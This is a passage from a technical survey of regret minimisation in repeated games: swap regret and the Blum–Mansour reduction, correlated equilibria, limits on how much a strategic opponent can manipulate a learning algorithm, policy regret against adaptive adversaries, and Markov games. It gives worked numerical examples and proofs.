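3. The learner draws its action from p.
4. Once the rewards u(b) are known, the learner credits copy a with the rewards p(a)·u(b).

Step 2 makes drawing an action directly from p equivalent to first drawing a copy from p and then drawing the action from that copy's probabilities.

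In an example round with two actions, copy A outputs 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and copy B outputs 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Step 2 requires p(A) = 0.8·p(A) + 0.4·p(B), so p(A) must be twice p(B). The source then sets A's reward to 0 and B's to 1.

| | Output for A | Output for B | Learner's probability of this action | Credited reward of A | Credited reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
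| Copy B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The learner's expected reward is 1/3. Copy A's own expected reward is 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.13, and copy B's is 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2, which also add up to 1/3. If the copies run exponential weights with ε = 1, copy A's probability for B rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and copy B's rises from 0.60 to 0.65. In the next round, the learner plays A with probability about 0.55 instead of 0.67.

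The proof that this works in general takes only a few lines. Let r be the most external regret per round that any copy can have, and let f be any rule that replaces each action a with f(a). Copy a does almost as well on its credited rewards as the fixed action f(a) would have done:

Σᵢ pᵢ(a) · Σ_b qᵢ,ₐ(b)·uᵢ(b) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ(a)·uᵢ(f(a)) − rn.

When these inequalities are summed over all k copies, each reward uᵢ(b) on the left has the coefficient Σₐ pᵢ(a)·qᵢ,ₐ(b), which step 2 made equal to pᵢ(b), so the left side is the learner's own expected total. The right side is the total it would have expected after applying the rule f, minus krn. Therefore no rule can gain more than krn, and the swap regret per round is at most kr.

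The copies need low external regret against arbitrary rewards, because the rewards credited to them depend on the learner's changing probabilities. An algorithm that works well only when rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution would not be enough, even if the source drew its rewards that way.

The reduction also corrects the mistake in the three-action game, where Mid's early losses kept the learner on Right. Hartline explains that the learner now starts collecting fresh data for Right when it switches to that action. Those data include almost nothing from the earlier rounds, so Mid soon leads and the learner switches to Mid.

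### How low the bound is

If every copy runs exponential weights, the external-regret bound from the first section applies to r, and the swap regret per round is at most

2kh·√(ln k / n).

A closer analysis improves this to

2h·√(k ln k / n).

The improvement is possible because the copies share the rewards of a single game. If nₐ is the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays action a, copy a's credited rewards add up to at most h·nₐ, and a suitable algorithm can keep its total regret to about 2h·√(nₐ ln k). Because the numbers nₐ sum to n, the sum of these regret bounds is largest when each nₐ is n/k, which gives the improved bound. The copies must adjust to nₐ as they go because it isn't known in advance. Hartline notes that exponential weights and perturbed follow the leader can both be modified to do this.

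With ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the basic bound is about 0.30 and the improved one about 0.10. The bound on external regret was 0.03, and the improved bound on swap regret takes ten times as many rounds to reach that level. Some extra rounds are unavoidable, because Blum and Mansour proved that an adaptive source can force swap regret per round of order √(k/n) when regret is measured on the actions the learner actually drew. For very large action sets, later methods avoid this limit by measuring regret on the learner's probabilities instead.

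The learner also has to solve a system of k equations in every round to find p. According to *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), this is the most computationally demanding part of such methods. It still takes far less computation than the most direct approach, which treats every possible replacement rule as a separate option. There are kᵏ such rules, or ten billion for ten actions.

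Bandit feedback complicates the reduction because the learner draws its action from p, so a copy may receive the reward of an action to which it assigned zero probability. Blum and Mansour therefore rescale the one observed reward before dividing it among the copies, and they require copies that work with such feedback. Their bound on swap regret per round then rises to order k·√(k ln k / n), which Stoltz (2005) improved to k·√(ln k / n).

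### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Swap regret first attracted attention because when every player in a game keeps their average swap regret low, the empirical distribution of their joint actions is approximately a *correlated equilibrium*. In the two-player version of this concept, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing any recommended action with another, as long as the other player follows the recommendations. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if, under the same condition, neither player can gain by deciding, before hearing the recommendation, to ignore it and play one fixed action.

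The three-action game shows the difference. Its 1,000 rounds correspond to a mediator who recommends (Up, Left) with probability 0.50, (Down, Left) with probability 0.05 and (Down, Right) with probability 0.45. If both players follow the recommendations, the source's expected payoff is 0.9 and the learner's is 0.

- Before hearing a recommendation, neither player can do better with a fixed action. The source would get 0.9 from always playing Down and −0.9 from always playing Up. The learner would get 0 from Mid or Right and −0.45 from Left. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.
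- A learner who hears "Right" knows that the source will play Down. Mid would then pay 1 instead of 0, so the learner should not follow the recommendation. The distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

Suppose a mediator picks a random round of a finished game and recommends to each player the action they took in that round. If a player replaces recommended actions according to some rule, their expected gain equals the average gain per round that the same rule would have given them in the game. Blum and Mansour conclude that if every player's swap regret is at most r per round, the distribution of past play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which no player can expect to gain more than r by replacing recommended actions. External regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one, which amounts to ignoring the recommendation. Low external regret for every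 player therefore guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

These results concern how often each pair of actions occurs over the whole game, and play need not converge. Hartline describes two players in a variant of rock-paper-scissors who take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current action. They cycle endlessly through the six pairs of actions that are not ties. These six pairs occur equally often, and this distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

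A source that wants to exploit a learner has no reason to keep its own swap regret low, so the two may not reach a correlated equilibrium. But if the learner's swap regret vanishes, its half of the equilibrium condition holds whatever the source does. Each action the learner plays in a non-vanishing share of the rounds is then close to a best response to the mix of actions the source used in those rounds, which caps what the source can gain.

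## Why low swap regret limits what the source can gain

Suppose the learner's swap regret is r per round. The source's average payoff per round is then at most

V + C·r,

where V is the source's Stackelberg value and C is a constant that depends only on the two payoff tables. As r tends to zero, any gain above V disappears, so a learner with vanishing swap regret is not manipulable. The bound holds even if the source reacts to everything the learner does, and the learner need not know the source's payoffs. Deng and colleagues first proved that the gain disappears. The proof below follows Hartline, whose version gives the explicit bound.

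### The proof

For each learner action b, let β(b) be the share of rounds in which the learner played b, and let x(b) be the source's average play in those rounds. For example, if the source played Up in 30 per cent of them, x(b) is the mixed strategy of playing Up with probability 0.3. Over those rounds, both sides earn on average what they would have earned if the source had committed to x(b) and the learner had replied with b.

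If b is a best reply to x(b), the source averages at most V in that group, because V is by definition the most it can get from any commitment and a best reply to it. But b may fall short of the best reply by some amount ρ(b) per round, and the source may then get more than V. A linear program gives the limit. It looks for the source's probabilities x that maximise

Σₐ x(a)·S(a, b)

subject to

Σₐ x(a)·[L(a, b′) − L(a, b)] ≤ ρ for every other action b′,

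where S and L are the payoffs of the source and the learner. In words, the source picks its favourite mixed strategy among those against which b costs the learner at most ρ.

A larger ρ loosens the constraints, so the maximum rises. By the theory of linear programming, it rises along a finite number of straight pieces, each no steeper than the one before. Since the maximum is at most V at ρ = 0, there is a constant C such that it never exceeds V + Cρ. Some actions are never a best reply to anything, and for these the program has no solution until ρ reaches a positive threshold, but the same bound holds if C is large enough. Let C be large enough for every action.

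Now weight the groups by their size. The source's overall average is at most

Σ β(b)·[V + C·ρ(b)] = V + C·r,

because Σ β(b)·ρ(b) is exactly the learner's swap regret per round.

In the three-action game, the 1,000 rounds divide into two groups:

| Learner played | Share of rounds | Source's average play | Learner's shortfall ρ | Source's limit at this ρ | Source's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
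| Left | 0.55 | Up 10/11, Down 1/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.45 | always Down | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the learner plays Right and the source plays Up with probability p, the learner loses 1 − 2p by not playing Mid, and the source gets 2 − 4p, twice as much. The source gets 0 when the learner plays Left and −2 when the learner plays Mid, whatever the source plays. So C is 2 in this game. With V = 0 and a swap regret of 0.45, the bound is 0.9, exactly what the source earned.

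Against a learner using the improved Blum–Mansour method, the same source could average at most about 0.15 over 10,000 rounds. In other games C can be far larger, and the bound then takes many more rounds to become useful.

In their original argument, Deng and colleagues instead separate the learner's actions into best replies and mistakes, and limit how often mistakes occur by dividing the total swap regret by the size of the smallest mistake. That size depends on the course of play and could shrink as the horizon grows. The linear program avoids this problem because C is the same for every course of play.

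### Learners that forecast the source

A learner can also reach the cap by making good forecasts. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, by Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, studies a learner that predicts the source's mixed strategy in every round and plays a best reply to its prediction. One application is security, where an attacker cannot see the exact odds that guards will patrol each target but can form beliefs about them.

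The learner's forecasts must be calibrated in a limited sense. For each action b, the average forecast over the rounds in which the forecast led the learner to play b must be close to the source's average strategy in those rounds. This requires one check per action, rather than the one per distinct forecast that standard calibration requires.

The proof of the cap again groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the group where the learner plays b, b is a best reply to every forecast, so it is also a best reply to their average. If the source had played that average forecast, it would have earned at most V in the group. Its real play differs from the average forecast only by the calibration error, so its payoff can exceed V only by an amount that goes to zero as the error does. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that calibration implies vanishing swap regret.

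The idealised learner in the three-action game acts as if it expected the source to play each action as often as it has in the past. During the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, its implied forecast for Up fell from 10/11 to 1/2, but the source never played Up. A calibrated learner could not have overestimated Up so badly for so long.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that the source can also reach V even if it does not know the learner's payoffs at the start. The source first tries out strategies and watches the replies, then repeats the best strategy it has found. The result requires the learner's forecasts to be calibrated over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds, so that the learner does not hold on to old beliefs. It also requires the learner's reply in the Stackelberg solution to be a best reply to more than a tiny fraction of the source's possible strategies.

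### When low external regret is enough

In a *constant-sum game*, the two sides' payoffs add up to the same number K in every cell of the payoff table. The proof for these games needs only one group containing all the rounds. Let x be the source's average play over the whole game and let e be the learner's external regret per round. The learner's average payoff is at least what the best reply to x would have earned, minus e. The source gets K minus the learner's payoff, so it averages at most what it would have earned by committing to x, plus e, which is at most V + e.

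The learner may still make mistakes in some rounds. But whatever the source gains from a mistake comes out of the learner's total payoff, and low external regret limits how far that total can fall. In the three-action game, by contrast, playing Right instead of Mid lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises the source's by 4.

The other easy case is a learner with two actions. Its swap regret is at most twice its external regret, so by the main theorem the source can gain at most V + 2C·e.

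### Why the learner needs low swap regret

The theorem leaves open whether an algorithm with high swap regret might also be safe in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that none is. Given any algorithm and any sequence of rewards on which its total swap regret is R, they construct a game in which a source earns R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it. The construction works as follows:

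1. Give the source one action for each round of the sequence. The learner's payoff for b against the source's action i is the reward that b had in round i.
2. Find the replacement rule f that would have gained the learner R.
3. Set the source's payoff to half of what the learner would have gained by playing f(b) instead of b. (Halving keeps the source's payoffs between −1 and 1 if the rewards are in that range.)

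If the source plays its actions in order, one per round, the learner faces the original sequence and behaves as before. The source then gets half of the total gain from f, or R/2. If the source instead committed to a mixed strategy, the learner would play a best reply b. Since f(b) cannot be better than a best reply, the source's payoff would be zero or negative.

In this game, the source has as many actions as there are rounds, so the game changes with the horizon. Mansour and colleagues replace these actions with 2ᵏ others, one for each way of assigning a reward of 1 or −1 to each of the learner's k actions. The source can reproduce any rewards between −1 and 1 by mixing these actions, so the same game works for every horizon. An algorithm whose swap regret does not vanish is therefore manipulable in some fixed game.

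The run of the three-action game gives an example. Only two different sets of rewards occur in it, so the source needs only two actions. The rule f replaces Right with Mid and leaves the other actions alone. The construction yields this game, with the source's payoff first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 |

The source earns 0.5 in each of the 450 rounds when the learner plays Right. This adds up to 225, which is half of the swap regret of 450. Except in the Mid column, the source's payoffs are a quarter of those in the original game.

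The source in this construction gains only from the learner's mistakes. A real source may have a different objective, so a learner with high swap regret is not necessarily at risk in the game it plays. But the learner needs low swap regret to be protected without knowing the source's objective.

### What the learner gets

A cap on the source's payoff does not mean that the learner does well. Low external regret already guarantees the learner a minimum long-run payoff, equal to the most it could secure against a source that only wanted to harm it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this minimum is the same for every algorithm with vanishing external regret and that no algorithm can guarantee more, so low swap regret doesn't raise it.

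In the three-action game the minimum is 0, which is what the manipulated learner earned. Against a learner with low swap regret, the source can get its Stackelberg value of 0 by always playing Up, which gives the learner 0.1 per round, or by playing Up half of the time, which gives the learner 0. Compared with the manipulated run, low swap regret lowers the source's payoff by 0.9 per round and raises the learner's by at most 0.1.

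Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms across all possible sources by describing each algorithm by its *menu*. The distribution of action pairs in a game, meaning the share of rounds in which each pair occurred, determines both sides' average payoffs. The menu is the set of all distributions that a source can bring about in the long run, together with their averages. When a learner commits to an algorithm, it in effect lets the source choose its favourite distribution from this menu.

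To be a menu, a set of distributions must be closed and contain all averages of its members. The only other requirement is that, for every mixed strategy x of the source, the set includes a distribution in which the source plays x and the learner's play is independent of the source's. This is necessary because the source can play x in every round.

All algorithms with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, as long as the learner has no redundant actions, such as two identical ones. The menu consists of every pairing of a mixed strategy for the source with a best reply by the learner, and the averages of such pairings. This follows from the grouping argument, which splits any course of play without swap regret into exactly these pairings. So a patient source can achieve the same outcomes against regret matching and the Blum–Mansour method, even though they choose actions in different ways.

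This is also the smallest menu that an algorithm with vanishing external regret can have. The source can play any x throughout, and the learner will come to best respond, so every such menu must include each of the pairings. A stricter kind of regret therefore could not rule out any more outcomes in these games.

### Which algorithms are worth choosing

One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if, in the long run, the learner does at least as well with it for every possible set of source payoffs and strictly better for some. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every algorithm with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal.

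An algorithm with vanishing external regret whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when the menu's worst items for the learner are the same as those on the menu for low swap regret. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Suppose an algorithm's menu includes the outcome in which both sides always make the same choice, with rock, paper and scissors each played a third of the time. The learner gets 0, the most it can guarantee, and no fixed action would have done better. But it would have won every round in which it played rock by playing paper instead, so the outcome has high swap regret. If the learner removes this item, a source that would have chosen it must choose another. No other item gives the learner less than 0, so removing this one can't hurt the learner.

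The standard algorithms can fail this test. In another game with three learner actions, the learner's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | 0 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| **Y** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For the first half of the game, the source plays N a third of the time and Y otherwise. B and C then tie for the highest total, and a mean-based learner can play C. In the second half the source always plays N, so C falls behind and the learner switches to B, whose total stays above A's until the end. The learner averages 1/6 in the first half and −1/6 in the second, or 0 overall. This is one of its worst outcomes, since it could have guaranteed 0 by always playing A. But playing A whenever it played B would have raised its overall average by 1/12.

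Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that in this game another algorithm dominates every member of *follow the regularised leader*, a family that includes exponential weights. The dominating algorithm often has high swap regret, so this result is not always a reason to switch to an algorithm with low swap regret.

Pareto-optimality is a weak standard. A learner that ignores all feedback and always plays the action containing the highest payoff in its table is also Pareto-optimal, even though its regret may be large. Infinitely many algorithms with vanishing external regret are Pareto-optimal too. To build one, the learner can start from the menu for low swap regret and add any outcomes without external regret that give it more than its guaranteed minimum.

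### What resistance to manipulation costs

Adding outcomes to the menu can benefit both sides. Suppose that in the three-action game (Up, Left) costs the source 0.1 instead of giving it 0:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −0.1, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The source's best commitment is now to play Up half of the time, or slightly more often to make sure that the learner plays Right. Against a learner with low swap regret, both sides therefore average about 0. Suppose the learner instead offers to repeat the following ten rounds for as long as the source cooperates:

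| Pair of actions | Rounds out of ten | Source earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) | 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| (Down, Mid) | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| (Down, Right) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The source averages 0.36 per round and the learner 0.24. The learner has no external regret, since always playing Mid would have averaged 0.2 and the other fixed actions less. Its swap regret is 0.4 per round, because Mid would have been better each time it played Right. If the source departs from the schedule, the learner switches to an algorithm with low swap regret for the rest of the game, and the source can then average no more than about 0. This learner is manipulable by the definition used here, yet it earns more than it would with low swap regret.

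The same effect occurs in contracts, where a principal pays an agent based on results. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, Guruganesh and colleagues (2024) proved that in some of these settings both parties gain if the agent runs a manipulable algorithm with low external regret.

To design a schedule like the one above, the learner has to know something about the source's payoffs. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes that the learner has a list of possible payoff tables for the source and a probability for each. The learner commits to an algorithm before the game, and the source, which knows its own table, responds to maximize its own payoff.

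If the learner insists on vanishing external regret, a linear program finds its best algorithm efficiently. The program assigns an outcome to each possible type of source so as to maximise the learner's expected payoff, under three conditions:

- The learner has no external regret in any of the outcomes.
- Each type likes its own outcome at least as much as any other type's.
- Each type gets at least its Stackelberg value, which it could secure anyway.

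The resulting algorithm follows the chosen outcome and switches to a low-swap-regret algorithm if the source deviates. For the modified three-action game, where the learner knows the source's payoffs exactly, the program gives the learner 23/63 (about 0.37) per round and the source its Stackelberg value of 0.

If the learner's list of types is wrong, its external regret still vanishes, but it loses the protection against manipulation that low swap regret would give. Dropping the requirement of low external regret could raise the learner's payoff further, but it makes the problem much harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a method for this case that is efficient only if the game or the list of types is small.

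### When both sides choose their algorithms

A player can also get less than it otherwise could by minimising its own swap regret against a learner that does the same. If both sides minimise swap regret in the two-by-two game from the first section, they settle on (Up, Left) and get 1 each. The source could average almost 2.5 by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead.

Brown and colleagues asked in which games two players using low-swap-regret algorithms would have no reason to switch to another algorithm. A player's best reply to an opponent with low swap regret is to play their Stackelberg strategy, so both players must already get their Stackelberg values for neither to gain by switching. Some pair of low-swap-regret algorithms can be stable in this way only if the game has a correlated equilibrium that gives both players these values. If every correlated equilibrium does so, all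 such pairs are stable. A computer can check both conditions efficiently.

Brown and colleagues proved that in almost every game without a *pure Nash equilibrium* (a pair of definite actions that are best replies to each other), at least one player gains by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. In almost every game, each player has only one Stackelberg solution, and the follower's action in it is not random. A correlated equilibrium that gave both players their Stackelberg values would have to be the solution for both. Since each player is the follower in the other's solution, both would have to play definite actions, which would make the pair a pure Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors are exceptions, but after almost any small random change to their payoffs, at least one player would gain by switching.

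Committing requires knowing the opponent's payoffs, which a player may not know. But a player can sometimes do better just by aiming for low external regret, a weaker guarantee than low swap regret. Brown and colleagues found games in which doing this against an opponent with low swap regret can help the player and never hurts. This is possible because the player's actions influence what a learning opponent does later, while both kinds of regret are calculated with the opponent's actions held fixed.

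## Regret that counts how the source would have reacted

External, internal and swap regret all leave out how a player's actions affect what its opponent does later. Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret* as an alternative that includes this effect.

Let the reward in round i depend on everything the learner has done so far, and write it as uᵢ(a₁, …, aᵢ). Per round,

Policy regret = (1/n) · [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a, …, a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(a₁, …, aᵢ) ].

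The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing a in every round. External regret replaces each term of that sum with uᵢ(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, a), which keeps the learner's actual past actions and changes only the current one. The two measures agree when the source is oblivious, because past actions then don't affect rewards.

When the source adapts to the learner, external regret and policy regret can be as far apart as possible. Suppose the reward is 0 in round one. In every later round, it is 1 if the learner's first action was B and 0 if it was A, whatever the learner does after round one. A learner that starts with A never gets any reward. Its external regret and swap regret are both zero, because both actions give the same reward in every round. But always playing B would have earned a total reward of n − 1 over n rounds, so the learner's policy regret is almost 1 per round.

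Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can lower its external regret without learning anything useful. Suppose some action makes the source set every reward to zero in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating that action has almost no external regret, because every other action would also have earned zero in those rounds.

### Tit-for-tat

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the same problem in a familiar game. The source picks the row, the learner picks the column, and the source's payoff comes first:

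| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The source plays *tit-for-tat*: it cooperates in round one and then copies the learner's previous action. Over 100 rounds, two simple learners compare as follows:

| Learner | Total earned | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 2 | 0 |
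| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 1.96 |

Whatever the source does in a round, defecting gives the learner a payoff at least 1 higher than cooperating does. External regret per round is therefore at least the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates. A learner with vanishing external regret ends up defecting in almost every round, the source copies it, and the learner's average payoff is about 1. Low swap regret has the same result because it implies low external regret.

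No learner can keep both policy regret and external regret low against this source. For its policy regret to vanish, the learner must average a payoff of about 3 per round. Each defection lowers its total payoff by at least 1 once the source has retaliated, so the learner has to cooperate almost always, and its external regret is then about 2 per round.

### A source that never forgets

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive source. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take any learner and find an action y that it picks in round one with some positive probability p. From round two on, the source gives a reward of 0 per round if the first action was y and 1 per round otherwise. The learner's expected reward in each of these rounds is p lower than if it had always played another action, however long the game lasts.

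The source can do more damage by giving rewards only to a learner that started with its least likely first action. With ten actions, that action has a probability of at most 1/10, so the policy regret is at least 0.9 per round from round two on. Randomising doesn't help the learner, because the source only needs to know the learner's first-round probabilities. More rounds don't help either, because the learner can't change its first action.

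Arora and colleagues also describe a source that defeats the bandit algorithm EXP3. In each round, the source sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to play it. EXP3 drifts towards playing all actions equally often and keeps losing a constant amount per round. If the learner stuck to one action instead, EXP3's formula would assign that action less and less probability, so the loss would shrink.

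### Playing in blocks

Low policy regret becomes possible if the source forgets. A source has *memory m* if its rewards depend only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, as does a fixed charge for changing actions. Against such a source, Arora and colleagues make an ordinary bandit algorithm play in blocks:

1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
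2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose an action, and play it for the whole block.
3. At the end, give the algorithm the block's average reward as if it came from a single round.

In blocks of 50 rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns an average of 3 per round, or 2.94 if the previous block was defection. Defecting earns an average of 1, or 1.08 if the previous block was cooperation. Cooperation now looks better in every block, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

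For rewards between 0 and 1, the total policy regret has three parts:

- **The algorithm's own regret.** The algorithm makes only n/τ choices. If its total external regret over J choices is at most C√J, its regret here is at most C√(n/τ), measured in block averages. Each block average stands for τ rounds, which makes C√(nτ) in total.
- **Transitions.** In the first m rounds of a block, the source may still be reacting to the previous block. Rewards in those rounds can differ by up to 1 from what the same action would have earned if the learner had always played it. After that they are identical. With n/τ blocks, this adds at most mn/τ.
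- **Leftover rounds.** An incomplete block at the end adds at most τ.

The total is at most

C√(nτ) + mn/τ + τ.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. At τ = n^(1/3), both grow in proportion to n^(2/3), so policy regret per round shrinks like n^(−1/3). External regret per round shrinks faster, like n^(−1/2).

For EXP3, C is √(7k ln k). With two actions, a source with memory 1 and a million rounds, Arora and colleagues' formula gives blocks of 47 rounds and bounds policy regret at about 0.043 per round. The corresponding bound on EXP3's external regret is about 0.003 per round.

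The learner doesn't need m as an input, although the bound applies only once the blocks are longer than m. If m is given, the learner can ignore the first m rewards of each block and adjust the block length. The bound then grows with the cube root of m instead of with m itself.

Blocks also work for a policy version of swap regret, which applies a replacement rule to the learner's whole history, so the source reacts to the replaced actions from the start. If the blocks run an algorithm with low swap regret, such as one built by Blum and Mansour's method, the learner has low policy swap regret.

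### Why the rate is no better

In 2012 it was open whether any method could make regret grow more slowly than n^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, answered this using bandit problems with switching costs, in which the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes its action. It proves that some sources force a total regret of at least n^(2/3)/40, even with two actions.

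In the hard cases, the rewards of both actions wander up and down together while one stays slightly ahead. The learner has to switch between the actions to tell which is better, because a good run with one may just mean that both rewards have risen. Suppose there are a million rounds and the better action is ahead by 0.01. Detecting that gap amid noise of size 1 takes on the order of 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the learner's regret. A learner that switches far less often has to guess, and playing the wrong action half of the time adds 5,000. Both amounts are of order n^(2/3), where n is the number of rounds.

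That proof allowed the rewards to drift without limit. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), by Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres, established the same rate for rewards between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors. Blocks are therefore close to optimal for sources with bounded memory. The result depends on bandit feedback. A learner that sees both rewards can compare them without switching, so its regret under switching costs grows only with √n.

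Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the remaining logarithmic factor for rewards that the source fixes in advance. Up to a constant, and as long as n is large compared with k, the best possible total is

k^(1/3) · n^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + n/k).

Learners that use simple blocks miss this bound by the logarithm in its denominator. Gan's learner switches between two actions at a random moment within each block and gives the most weight to the rewards just before and after the switch. Those rewards show the gap between the two actions more clearly because they have little time to drift.

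### Choosing between policy regret and external regret

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, in general, policy regret and external regret can conflict. In the simplest version of their example, the learner earns 1/2 for playing A after two rounds of A, 1 for playing B after two rounds of A, and nothing otherwise. Always playing A earns the best possible average, 1/2 per round. But B would have earned 1 each time, so the external regret is 1/2 per round.

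To avoid this regret, the learner must play B almost every time it has just played A twice. At least two rounds without any reward then follow, so it can average at most 1/3, for example by repeating A, A, B. Its policy regret is at least 1/6 per round. (The published proof claims that such a learner earns almost nothing, which this cycle disproves, but the theorem still holds.)

Where the two conflict, low policy regret is not always the better choice, because it exposes the learner to threats. In Conitzer's two-by-two game from the first section, the source's Stackelberg value is 2.5, and low external regret guarantees the learner about 0.5 per round. Suppose the source plays Down whenever the learner's last action was Left, and otherwise plays Up with probability 0.9. The long-run averages are:

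| Learner always plays | Source earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The better fixed action is Right, so a learner that plays in blocks settles on it. The source then averages 2.9, well above its Stackelberg value, and the learner gets a fifth of what low external regret would have guaranteed. The block method is therefore manipulable even in a game with two learner actions, where low external regret is enough to prevent manipulation. A learner with low policy regret adjusts to the source's reactions whether they are part of its environment or a threat designed to exploit it.

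Arora, Dinitz and colleagues found one case in which the conflict disappears. If both players use *stable* algorithms with vanishing external regret, their policy regret vanishes too. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m actions barely changes its action probabilities. Exponential weights and EXP3 are stable at their usual learning rates. Tit-for-tat isn't stable, because a single defection by the opponent changes its next action completely.

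This result uses a weaker definition of policy regret, in which the alternative action replaces only the learner's most recent m actions. A longer deviation can still earn the learner more. In Conitzer's game, two such algorithms again settle on (Up, Left), but a row player that had always played Down would have averaged about 2 per round instead of 1, so the policy regret over the whole game is about 1 per round. The weaker definition does not capture this regret because the opponent hardly changes its play within m rounds.

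When both players have low policy regret in this sense, their play approaches what Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call a *policy equilibrium*, in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action, given how the other would react. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but not the reverse. If both players of the prisoner's dilemma use tit-for-tat, for instance, permanent cooperation is a policy equilibrium but not a coarse correlated equilibrium, since either player would gain by defecting if the other kept cooperating.

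### Games with changing states

So far, the learner's actions have affected later rewards only through the source. In a *Markov game*, they also change the *state*, the situation in which both sides act next. The game has n episodes of H steps each, S possible states and A learner actions. Before each episode, the learner chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state at each step, and the source responds with a policy of its own. An example is a government that sets tax rates while citizens decide where to live.

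Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) showed in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that limiting the source's memory is no longer enough to make learning practical. Here, a source has memory m if it responds only to the learner's latest m policies, including the current one.

| Source | Total policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least proportional to n |
| Limited memory, but its rule may change between episodes | At least of order √(n·(SA)^H) |
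| Limited memory and a fixed rule | At least of order min(n, A^(HS)) |
| Limited memory, a fixed rule and consistent responses | At most of order √n, apart from logarithms |

The third row reflects the number of possible policies. With two actions, five states and four steps, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. If the source may respond in completely different ways to two almost identical policies, the learner has to try every policy. Seeing the source's policy after each episode doesn't help, because it doesn't show how the source would have responded to a different policy from the learner.

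A source is *consistent* if its response in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's policies do in that state and step. In the same example, the learner then has to learn only 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 responses. When the source remembers the last m policies and m is greater than one, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm repeats each policy it tests. It discards the first m − 1 episodes, while the source still remembers earlier policies, and collects data from the rest. It then drops policies that look clearly worse than the best one.

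This rate is better than n^(2/3) because the source's rule never changes. In the switching-cost problem, rewards drift, so the learner must keep switching to compare its actions. With a fixed rule, measurements from different times remain comparable, so a few long tests are enough.

The algorithms search through all policies, so the computation grows exponentially. The bound for longer memories gets worse if the learner can reach some states only with very low probability. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that this is unavoidable but have no proof.

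Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended the √n rate to learners that cannot see the state directly. The result assumes that:

- the source follows a fixed rule that depends on the learner's latest m policies;
- its response at each step changes only gradually with what it would expect the learner to do at that step;
- a few consecutive observations are enough to tell different versions of the game's dynamics apart.

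An extension also covers sources whose memory is unlimited but fades at a constant rate. Arora proves a matching lower bound of order √n that holds even if the learner sees everything and the source never reacts, so under these assumptions an adaptive source does not worsen the rate in n.

The assumptions about the source's responses exclude some strategic sources, though. A source that plans ahead within an episode will steer towards a state only if it likes what the learner would do there, so its response in one state depends on the learner's policy in others. This violates the consistency assumption, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested source has reason to be consistent. A source that plays exact best replies can also violate the assumption of gradual change, because its best reply may jump after a tiny change in the learner's policy.

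### Assistance games

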